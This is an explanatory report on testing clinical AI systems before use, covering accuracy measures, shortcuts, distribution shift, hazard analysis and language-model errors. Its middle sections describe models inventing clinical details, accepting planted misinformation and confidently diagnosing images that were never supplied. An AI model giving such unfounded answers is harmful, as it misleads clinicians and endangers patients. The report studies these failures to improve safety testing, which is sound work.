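# Testing medical AI before it reaches patients: unexpected behaviour, the harm it does and how to find it in time

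## What makes a clinical AI system trustworthy, and how its performance is measured

A clinical AI system is software that uses a trained model to inform or make a decision about a patient's care. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. During training, a computer tunes those settings on past examples until the outputs come close to the known answers. Nobody writes the resulting rule by hand, so developers learn what a model does mainly by running it on cases whose answers they already have and counting the errors. The result holds for cases like those in the test. A hospital's next patients may be older, use a different scanner or word their questions differently, and a system that performed well in development can then produce unexpected output. Testing before release aims to find such output before it can affect a patient's care.

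### Three kinds of system

A risk score is a number that software computes from hospital records. Every hour, a program on a ward might recalculate each patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from their age, temperature, heart rate and blood results. It would alert a nurse once the chance exceeded 10%.

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category. A typical one checks chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list.

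A language model reads and writes text, so a parent might describe a child's fever and rash and ask whether to go to hospital, or a doctor might paste in a patient's drug list and ask whether it is safe to add an antibiotic. The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) separates advice to patients from advice to clinicians. It covers large multi-modal models, which can take in images and other data as well as text, and lists inaccurate, incomplete or false output as a risk in both uses. For clinicians, it adds automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and a gradual loss of skill. For patients, it adds manipulation, loss of privacy and less contact with clinicians.

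How testers can score a clinical AI system depends on the form of its output. A risk score or a classifier produces a number or a label, which testers can compare with what the patient turned out to have. A language model produces prose. Two differently worded answers may both be acceptable, and a single answer may contain both correct and dangerous advice. Standard accuracy measures therefore apply directly to risk scores and image classifiers, but they apply to language models only where the answer is a choice, such as going to hospital or staying at home, and somebody has to read and judge any other advice.

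### Trustworthiness as a set of claims

*Advocating for trust in and trustworthy AI to transform evidence synthesis* describes trust as users' perception of a system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system itself. Staff on a ward can trust a bad product or ignore a good one, so surveys of user confidence cannot establish whether a system is trustworthy.

It helps testers to treat trustworthiness as six separate claims: the system is accurate for its intended patients; its results stay stable when equipment, staff or patients change; it works as well for one group as for another; its users can operate it safely; its records let an investigator reconstruct what happened; and a person can catch and overrule its mistakes. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so a single accuracy figure leaves most of them untested.

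The most detailed published definition of trustworthy clinical AI is *FUTURE-AI* (2025), a guideline in the medical journal *BMJ* on which 117 experts from 50 countries agreed. It has six principles (fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability) and 30 recommended practices. An earlier version by Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), also titled *FUTURE-AI*, describes how the group reached agreement. Small working groups drafted 55 recommendations, which a growing panel then rated and reworded over two years. The panel rejected drafts that drew strong objections, mostly those that prescribed a specific method. Every remaining recommendation passed the final vote with less than 5% disagreement. The consensus is therefore on aims. On robustness, for instance, Lekadir and colleagues tell developers to list the sources of variation a system will meet and test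 against them, but leave the choice of test to the developer.

WHO's definition is a set of six ethical principles, which it issued in 2021 after consulting 20 experts. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), a reissue of WHO's guidance by the UN's telecommunications agency, lists protecting human autonomy first, and well-being, safety and the public interest second. The other four require that people can see and understand how a system works, that somebody takes responsibility and answers for its results, that it includes all groups and treats them equitably, and that it is responsive and sustainable. UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) explains that autonomy comes first because people must remain in control of medical decisions.

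The WHO and *FUTURE-AI* lists each have six principles, and both cover fairness, accountability and explanation. Robustness, the property closest to the problem of unexpected behaviour, is a separate principle only in *FUTURE-AI*. Human control comes first in WHO's list, while *FUTURE-AI* includes it under usability, as one of five recommendations. The lists differ partly because WHO wrote its 2021 guidance for health ministries and other government bodies, while Lekadir and colleagues wrote *FUTURE-AI* for people who build and install the software.

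| Claim | Place in *FUTURE-AI* | Nearest WHO principle | State of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for the intended patients | Universality | Well-being, safety and the public interest | Standard measures exist; each project sets its own pass mark |
| Stable under change | Robustness | No separate principle | Methods exist, such as repeat scans and added noise; no agreed amount of change |
| Fair across groups | Fairness | Inclusiveness and equity | Several measures, which can conflict |
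| Usable | Usability | No separate principle | Questionnaires and timed tasks |
| Traceable | Traceability | Responsibility and accountability | Auditors can inspect logs; no agreed measure of whether the logs suffice |
| Overseen | Part of usability | Autonomy | No standard test |

There is no agreed test for fairness, and Lekadir and colleagues name several measures of it. One compares sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the system flags, between groups. Another, statistical parity, compares the share of each whole group that the system flags, and their example of a criterion is a difference of no more than 0.1. If a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, a system that makes no mistakes will flag 30% and 10%. It will have perfect sensitivity in both groups but fail on parity, because the difference is 0.2. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results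 therefore has a good chance of finding one that the system passes.

Similarly, to assess explainability, testers can check whether an explanation matches what the model computed or ask a panel of doctors whether it makes clinical sense. An explanation may do well on one check and badly on the other. Lekadir and colleagues rate 26 of their 30 practices as "highly recommended" for systems about to enter use, but evaluating explanations is one of the four they rate lower.

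Human oversight has the widest gap between how important people consider it and the means they have of checking it. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026), López Medina and colleagues scored 46 frameworks for evaluating clinical AI against ten UNESCO ethical principles. Transparency and explainability featured in 70% of the frameworks, while human oversight featured in 24.4%, the lowest share of any principle. Even a framework that mentions oversight may cover only whether clinicians have the power to overrule the system, and not whether they do so when it is wrong, which an experiment can measure.

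In *How to achieve trustworthy artificial intelligence for health* (2020), Bærøe, Miyata-Sturm and Henden argued that the European Union's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI leave too much to local discretion to foster trustworthy systems worldwide. The same objection applies to *FUTURE-AI*. Its defenders can reply that applications differ too much for a uniform test. Skin colour, for example, matters to a system that looks for skin cancer, and breast density to one that reads mammograms. These differences are a good reason to let each project list its own hazards, but a weaker reason to let it decide, perhaps late in development, what level of performance is acceptable.

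### The basic measures

Accuracy is the claim with the most established measures. In *TRIAGE*, Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026) work through an example of a screening test for a heart disorder in 1,000 people, 200 of whom have it.

| | Has the disorder | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 700 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

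Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the system flags (160 out of 200, or 0.80). Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag (700 out of 800, or 0.875). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are sick (160 out of 260, or about 0.62).

A doctor with a flagged patient in front of her needs the positive predictive value, and that figure depends on how common the disorder is (its prevalence) as well as on the system:

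PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the example, prevalence is 20%. If a clinic uses the same test where only 2% of people have the disorder, and sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the formula gives 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.1225), or about 0.12. About one in nine flagged patients then has the disorder, compared with six in ten before. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, hides this problem because at 2% prevalence a program that never flags anyone is right 98% of the time.

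Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. If a lower threshold raises sensitivity in the heart example to 0.90 and cuts specificity to 0.75, the test finds 180 of the 200 sick people instead of 160, but flags 200 healthy people instead of 100. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless follow-up. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a set of proposals for safe AI in radiology, points out that a hospital that checks a model on its own data can also compare thresholds for its own patients.

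The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a model's performance over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patients score 0.5 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible sick-healthy pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Developers like the AUROC because it lets them compare models without choosing a threshold, but a hospital has to choose one. Fazilati and colleagues also warn that the AUROC can make a model look too good when the condition is rare.

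Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Of 100 patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 should go on to have the event; if only 10 do, the model overstates their risk twofold. The AUROC does not detect this error, because doubling every patient's predicted risk does not change their ranking. On the ward with the sepsis alert, a nurse who expects a call when a patient's risk is 10% would get one when the true risk is 5%. Evaluation frameworks often omit calibration. In the review by López Medina and colleagues, 31.8% of frameworks covered technical measures such as sensitivity and the AUROC, and 15.9% covered clinical ones such as predictive values or calibration.

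All of these figures are estimates, and smaller tests give less precise ones. At the 95% confidence level, a sensitivity of 0.80 measured in 200 sick patients is compatible with a true value from about 0.74 to 0.85. With only 20 sick patients, the range is about 0.58 to 0.92.

### Known error and unexpected behaviour

The heart test misses 40 of every 200 people who are ill. That is a serious failing, but a hospital that knows the figure can decide whether 40 is too many to justify buying the test. If it does buy the test, it can warn doctors not to rule out the disorder on a negative result alone, arrange repeat tests for patients with symptoms, and staff its clinic for 260 follow-up appointments.

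Unexpected behaviour is output that a system's makers and users had no reason to expect from its earlier tests. It can occur without changing the overall error rate. Suppose that 50 of the 200 sick patients come from one clinic with older equipment, and that the test misses 30 of them but only 10 of the other 150. Overall sensitivity is still 0.80, but at that clinic it is 0.40, and doctors there who rely on the published figure will send home more than half of their sick patients. Fazilati and colleagues report a milder case in a system that distinguishes three types of irregular heartbeat. Its sensitivity was 77% when they pooled all patients but 69% when they gave each type equal weight, because it did worse on the rarer types.

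Much unexpected behaviour begins with a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. A distribution shift is a difference between these two sets of data as a whole. Examples are the fall in prevalence from 20% to 2%, and the change in images when a classifier built on scans from 1.5 tesla MRI scanners is installed at a hospital with a 0.5 tesla scanner. An out-of-distribution input is a single case unlike anything in the data the model was built on, such as the record of a four-year-old entered into a risk score built on patients aged 18 to 90.

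The two call for different checks. Cardoso and colleagues propose that hospitals automatically confirm, before a model runs, that each image is of the right type and body part, was taken with scanner settings within specified bounds, and is of adequate quality. This would stop a knee X-ray from reaching a chest classifier, but it would not detect the fall in prevalence, since each patient at the new clinic may closely resemble someone in the original data. To detect that, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients. Cardoso and colleagues add that many products have no built-in safety mechanism, and that their makers rely on large development datasets to represent the target patients well enough.

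### The tests in order

Developers and hospitals can look for these failures by running the cheapest and safest tests first, starting with stored data and ending with patients under treatment. Before each step, they set a pass mark that the system must reach to go on to the next. Regulators and other outside bodies may check or repeat parts of the work.

1. Intended use, hazards and pass marks: what is the system for, what could go wrong, and which results would stop its release?
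2. External validation: does the finished model stay accurate and well calibrated on patients from other hospitals and periods?
3. Stress tests: where does it fail when testers alter the inputs or pick out unusual cases and small groups?
4. Harm tests for language models: does the advice omit an action the patient needs, or recommend one that harms?
5. Tests with users: do clinicians or patients make better decisions with the system than without it, and do they notice when it is wrong?
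6. Silent trial: does the system work on current patients in the hospital that will use it, while its output stays hidden from the staff who treat them?
7. Supervised first use and randomised trials: once the output influences care, do patients do better?

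## How unexpected outputs arise and how they harm patients

A trained model applies the same calculation to every case. Its output can surprise people when new cases differ from those it was trained on, when it has learned a pattern with no medical meaning, or when it has no basis for judging the input. Language models can also invent facts, leave out necessary advice, or answer the same question differently when it is reworded. An error harms a patient only if a clinician or patient acts on it, and they are more likely to do so when the output looks plausible.

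### Changes in patients, equipment and disease

A distribution shift can begin with the patients. In the heart example, the fall in prevalence left sensitivity unchanged, but a change in the mix of patients can lower it. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones. In a teaching hospital where 80% of the sick patients have severe cases, its sensitivity is 0.82. In a general practice where only 20% do, it is 0.58, even though the software performs the same on each type of case. Cardoso and colleagues give the example of lung nodules, whose common types differ between countries. They add that developers often train on patients who meet a study's entry criteria, while a hospital has to treat whoever arrives.

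The data can also change while the patients stay the same. If a laboratory switches its glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, a normal result goes from about 90 to about 5, and a risk score designed for the old unit will treat 5 as dangerously low. Equipment can differ even within one building. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues discovered late in their work on *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) that Mount Sinai Hospital in New York used one manufacturer's X-ray machines on its wards and another's in its emergency department. The hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white.

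The link between findings and disease can also change, which researchers call concept drift. A model that uses blood results to predict death will overstate the risk once a better treatment becomes available, because more patients with the same results will survive. As with a fall in prevalence, only comparing predictions with outcomes reveals the problem, and the outcomes may take months to arrive. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review, lists concept drift, changes in the data and a gradual loss of calibration among the failures that often emerge only once a system is in use.

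### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. The best-known demonstration is the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in 1.2% from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

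A model trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each training hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined figure was higher because it included comparisons between patients at different hospitals, and the hospital was itself a strong predictor of pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images from the two hospitals, while NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. In a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, there is therefore a 73% chance that the first was at Mount Sinai and the second at NIH. A program that used only the hospital's name would rank all of those pairs correctly, along with half of the same-hospital pairs by chance, so its AUROC should be about 0.86, and the measured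 value was 0.861.

This shortcut requires a model to recognise the hospital from the image. A separate network did so correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

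To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in all five, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
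| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced model did worst at the hospitals that supplied its data and best in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the 95% range for the lowest AUROC runs from 0.552 to 0.730. But all four models trained on unbalanced sets scored lower there than the balanced one. A developer who chose among these models by internal AUROC would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

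Two years later, the COVID-19 pandemic produced an extreme version of the same problem. Images of the new disease were scarce, so many research groups took their positive cases from one source and their negative cases from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this type by combining 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Every systematic difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. They built a second dataset, which they expected to have fewer shortcuts, from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They then tested the models trained on each dataset on images from the other.

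DeGrave and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from a model's own dataset and between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over chance. Simpler models had the same gap. The researchers also considered whether the gap arose because the Spanish hospitals counted patients as positive on a laboratory test even when their lungs looked normal. The gap remained when the researchers counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

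Testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from either dataset. If men at both sites are more likely to be positive, recognising men can make a model more accurate at both. Zech and colleagues discuss a more direct danger, that a model may learn to detect the chest tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, because many X-rays of the condition show the tube. Such a model would score well at any hospital that treats the condition this way, but could miss a patient in the emergency department who has no tube yet.

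These studies examined an earlier generation of models, and there is little sign that the COVID-19 classifiers guided treatment. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the COVID-19 team worked, reported that one of the flawed models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors relied on laboratory tests. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that shortcuts are not confined to COVID-19 or to particular types of model, and that adding data does not necessarily remove them. Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular public COVID-19 dataset, but none in three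 datasets that medical professionals had curated.

### Confident answers without a basis

Most classifiers have no way to answer "neither". A typical one adds up the evidence in the input to get a score, z, and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a simple model of adult deterioration uses only heart rate, with z = 0.1 × (heart rate − 110). An adult with a heart rate of 80 has a z of −3 and a predicted risk of 5%. A healthy baby with a heart rate of 140, which is normal at that age, has a z of +3 and a predicted risk of 95%. The formula applies a pattern learned from adults to a patient unlike any of them. It doesn't account for how many similar patients were in the training data, so this 95% looks the same as one based on thousands of cases.

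Image classifiers often end by converting a log-odds score into a probability. In one example from DeGrave and colleagues, a COVID-negative X-ray scored −13.86, or odds of about one in a million that the patient had the disease. When the team replaced its left-right marker with one from a positive image, the score rose to −0.01, a probability of about 50%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, almost none moved the score as much. This is a single pair of images, but it shows that an extreme probability can depend on a detail outside the patient's body.

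A shift can also make a whole set of predictions too confident or too cautious. On a graph of observed against predicted risk, a well-calibrated model follows a line with a slope of 1. When Zech and colleagues applied the Mount Sinai model to NIH patients, the slope was 0.047, so the predictions were far too widely spread. When they applied the NIH model to Mount Sinai patients, the slope was 10.4, so the predictions were far too close together.

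Cardoso and colleagues describe safeguards that include an uncertainty estimate, used to refer doubtful cases to a clinician, and a comparison of several independent models to look for disagreement. Both need their own tests on unfamiliar inputs, since models trained on the same flawed data may all make the same mistake.

### Invented content in language models

A language model writes an answer one piece of text at a time, choosing each piece from those its training made likely in that context. The same process produces both real and invented drug names, and both appear in fluent medical prose.

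Planting a falsehood in a question can lead a model to invent further details. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 patient descriptions, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. A safe answer would question the made-up item, but 50% to 82% of answers, depending on the model, elaborated on it. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate across six models from 66% to 44%, and the rate for the best-performing model, GPT-4o, from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always choose the most likely text made no significant difference, so random variation was not the main cause.

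*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such experiments, classifies this one as unlike real use because the researchers misled the models on purpose. The rates therefore don't measure how often ordinary consultations go wrong. The models tested are also well behind current ones. But false statements get into medical records through copying and transcription errors, and a later experiment came closer to that situation. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study in which researchers added one false recommendation to real hospital discharge notes. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice. The whole study covered nine models and more than a million prompts.

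Models also invent details when nobody has planted false ones. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions. The average number of invented entries per run was 2.95 for GPT-5.6, 3.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.69 for Claude Opus 5. About one of these per run concerned medication. Gemini invented fewer medication entries than GPT-5.6 but more entries overall, so a hospital's choice between them could depend on which errors it counts. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) makes the same point about orthodontic advice. An overall rate counts a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol equally, but a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

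### Answers about images that are not there

Many language models also accept images, and an upload can fail. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about pictures without attaching any, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, without mentioning that the image was missing. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when prompts included the extra instructions that testers often add.

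The invented diagnoses tended to be of serious disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a brain scan, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each, without supplying any images. Some answers were "normal" or noted the missing image, but more named a disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent action. If a patient's skin photograph failed to upload, the model could still diagnose cancer.

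Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this failure because many questions can be answered from their wording. Across six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without access to the X-rays. It relied on the wording much as the pneumonia model relied on the hospital's identity. The team also removed every microscopy question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This eliminated 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Part of that fall comes from the selection, since questions answered correctly by a lucky guess were also removed.

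Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the behaviour to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for giving a high probability to the recorded answer. They compare the best model that uses the image with the best model that ignores it. The gap in their training losses is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where A is the answer, V the image, Q the question and H the remaining uncertainty. If the wording alone allows a correct yes-or-no guess 95% of the time and the image settles the matter, the gap is 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if the wording gave no clue. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to use the image. Standard training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model never gets a penalty for answering without evidence.

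To supply that penalty, Ahmed and colleagues retrained ten models on questions paired with blank or wrong images, for which the correct response was to decline. The models answered as though the evidence were there in 45% to 88% of such cases before retraining and in 3% to 18% afterwards. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, which in a hospital could be another patient's X-ray. Retraining also led to refusals of valid images, at rates between 3.5% and 25% across four runs with the same model.

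### Omissions and irrelevant wording

An omission is harder to spot than an invention, because everything in the answer may be correct and the reader has to know what is missing. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reviewing AI errors in hospitals, gives five illustrative cases. In one, a model recommends an antibiotic for a urinary infection but does not mention that the drug strengthens the effect of the patient's blood thinner, which raises the risk of bleeding. In another, a model plans care around an operation for a patient on long-term steroids but leaves out the extra steroids the patient may need to avoid a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The cases show how omissions happen, but not how often they do.

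Answers can also change with details that have no medical relevance. In the experiment with altered discharge notes, the researchers presented each false claim once in neutral form and ten more times with a different faulty argument attached, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*. Models accepted false claims most readily when they were written in authoritative clinical prose. Mui and colleagues describe a related danger in triage, where a bystander's reassurance that a patient seems fine can lead a model to underrate an emergency. A developer who tests only one version of each question will miss both effects. Even an identical question may produce different answers, because many language models generate text partly at random.

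### From a wrong output to an injured patient

Suppose that a hospital group puts 100,000 questions a year to a language model. The expected number of injuries is

questions × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers acted on × share of those actions that injure

In an invented example, a system gives 100,000 answers a year, 2% of them are wrong, staff act on 30% of the wrong answers, and 5% of those actions injure someone. That makes 30 injuries a year. If staff acted on 10% of the wrong answers, there would be 10 injuries, and if they acted on 90%, there would be 90. A benchmark can estimate only the error rate, and even that estimate may not hold for real questions.

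The evidence is strongest for wrong outputs and for the lack of visible warning signs. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' reasoning about real images and their reasoning about missing ones. A classifier easily detected the inverted X-rays at Mount Sinai, but Zech and colleagues noticed them only when they went through the images by hand. Experiments on automation bias also provide direct evidence that people act on wrong advice, and El Arab and colleagues found signs of this bias in the studies they reviewed.

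The idea that a model repeats an error across many patients is mostly an inference from how software works. A doctor with a mistaken belief about a drug affects her own patients, and a colleague may correct her. If 40 hospitals install the same version of a model, a fault in it can affect similar patients at all of them until somebody finds it. A second opinion will not help if it comes from the same model. The inference is sound for a fixed risk score or classifier, which gives the same output for the same input, but less certain for language models, whose answers vary with the wording and from one attempt to the next.

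The last step, from a wrong action to an injury, has the least direct evidence. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 eligible studies of clinical AI after development. Few of these were of systems in live use, and the evidence came mainly from rich countries and radiology. They did not search regulators' databases or manufacturers' reports, which might contain records of injuries.

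### Known incidents and missing reports

Some failures of products in or near clinical use are public. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a report from the American think tank Paragon Health Institute, cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave doctors unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations, and a widely used sepsis model that predicted much less accurately than its developer had reported. Both faulty systems reached clinicians or hospitals, but the report does not identify any patient injured by either one.

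A short list of known injuries would be weak evidence of safety, because an injury becomes known only if somebody notices the error and connects it with the software. The error can be hard to notice, since a patient who dies of sepsis after a missed alert looks much like one who dies of sepsis despite good care. Hospital incident forms can capture the harm, but Mui and colleagues point out that they are not usually designed to preserve the input, the output, the model version or what the user saw on the screen. Monitoring average performance can reveal a decline but rarely explains what happened to a particular patient. If the manufacturer has updated the model since the incident, investigators may be unable to reproduce the output.

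Responsibility is also hard to divide. When a clinician approves a bad recommendation, the hospital may record a prescribing error without mentioning the software. When patients consult a chatbot at home, hospital records may not show it, and the review process that Mui and colleagues propose does not cover these patients.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device after its release. But according to Paragon Health Institute, the agency has said that this authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much. Until 2019, a separate reporting programme kept many adverse events involving medical devices of all kinds out of public view.

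## Stating the intended use, listing the hazards and setting pass marks

Before running any test cases, a developer writes down what the system is for, works out how it could harm a patient, and decides which results would stop its release. The hospital that installs the system then does the same for its own patients, staff and equipment.

A hypothetical product would sort chest X-rays by urgency for a hospital group that takes 100,000 of them a year. About 1% of the images, or 1,000 a year, show a collapsed lung. Radiologists currently read images in order of arrival, after an average wait of four hours.

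### The intended-use statement

Suppose the developer describes the product as "software that uses AI to help prioritise chest X-rays". One tester might try it on adults with large lung collapses and measure a sensitivity of 0.95. Another might include children, small collapses and images from portable machines, and measure 0.70. Both results would be correct, but a hospital couldn't use either to judge whether the product works, because the description doesn't say which patients, conditions and X-ray machines it is meant for.

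The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) calls the intended use the "intended purpose". MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023) says the statement should cover what the software does and where it fits into care, which patients it is for, who uses it, and the setting, including the equipment it works with. If a maker does not specify the patients, MHRA assumes the widest possible group and expects evidence for all of them. Its general check is whether a study could test every claim in the statement.

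A better statement for the invented product would be:

> The software labels frontal chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments as urgent or routine. It labels an image urgent if it detects signs of a collapsed lung, and moves that image to the top of the radiologist's reading list. It works with fixed X-ray machines of models A and B. A radiologist reads every image. The software is not for children or for images from portable machines. A routine label does not rule out disease.

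The patients and machines named in the intended-use statement determine which images belong in the external validation, and the exclusions give testers inputs that the software should refuse. The sentence about radiologists is a claim about how staff behave, which the hospital can check during a trial.

The MHRA gives the example of a product for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The maker's draft intended-use statement covers "patients with diabetes", although the product was trained only on data from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. The rewritten version covers only that group and the earliest stage of the disease, and only use by trained optometrists with named scanners. It also specifies a sensitivity of at least 97% and a specificity of at least 88%, so a test can show whether the claim is false.

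Even when the intended use is stated precisely, the test data must match it. In another MHRA example, a maker intends its gall bladder cancer software for family doctors examining adults aged 18 to 70. The test images came from specialists at a single centre, who used one type of ultrasound machine. The patients were aged 43 to 79, and more than 80% were women. The maker has to run a new study with family doctors and narrow the intended age range to 45 to 75, which delays approval by two years.

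Language models are harder to keep within their intended use because they can produce text on any subject. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes trials of new products under the regulator's supervision, including TORTUS, which writes up consultations. Without active guardrails (software that restricts or filters a model's output), about 39% of real notes showed signs of possible output beyond the product's intended use, compared with 20% with guardrails. MHRA adds that a disclaimer does not prevent such output. Developers therefore have to test whether a language model stays within its intended use, as well as how well it performs there.

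### Listing the hazards

The standard method for managing risk in medical devices is ISO 14971, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Makers identify hazards, estimate the risk from each, reduce the risks that are too high, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the product once it is in use. Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. ISO (2019) requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels.

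England's National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that install and use their products, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The division matters because some controls depend on the hospital. Under NHS guidance, hospitals in England have the right to ask for the manufacturer's safety report, which lists the controls the manufacturer has built in and those it has left to the hospital.

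The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England's focus groups identified AI governance as a gap. In June, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it does not cover language models or other generative AI. Developers of these systems can follow the general method, but have to work out the typical failures themselves.

A common way to find hazards is failure mode and effects analysis. A team follows the X-ray from the machine to the patient's treatment and asks at each step what could fail, why, and what would happen to the patient. It rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. Besides engineers, the team needs clinicians who know the daily routine. An engineer may not know, for instance, that emergency doctors sometimes send patients home before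 a radiologist has read the image.

For the invented product, with each rating from 1 to 5, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff take "routine" to mean "normal" and send a patient home too early | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 | Change the label to "awaiting radiologist"; no discharge without a report | Doctors work through simulated cases, some with wrong labels |
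| An update to an X-ray machine changes the contrast, and the software misses more cases | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | Automatic contrast check; images that fail it go to a radiologist at once | Stored images with altered contrast |
| The software labels an untreated collapsed lung as routine | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 | A radiologist reads every image within six hours | Sensitivity on images without a chest tube, from other hospitals |
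| The software labels a child's X-ray | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 | Age check before the model runs | 300 children's X-rays, none of which should get a label |
| The server fails and images do not reach the reading list | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 | The list returns to order of arrival | A rehearsed shutdown |

The server failure is as severe as the missed collapsed lung but ranks far below it because radiologists would notice an empty list within minutes. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a similar contrast, with each factor scored out of 10. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, and an unstable model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240.

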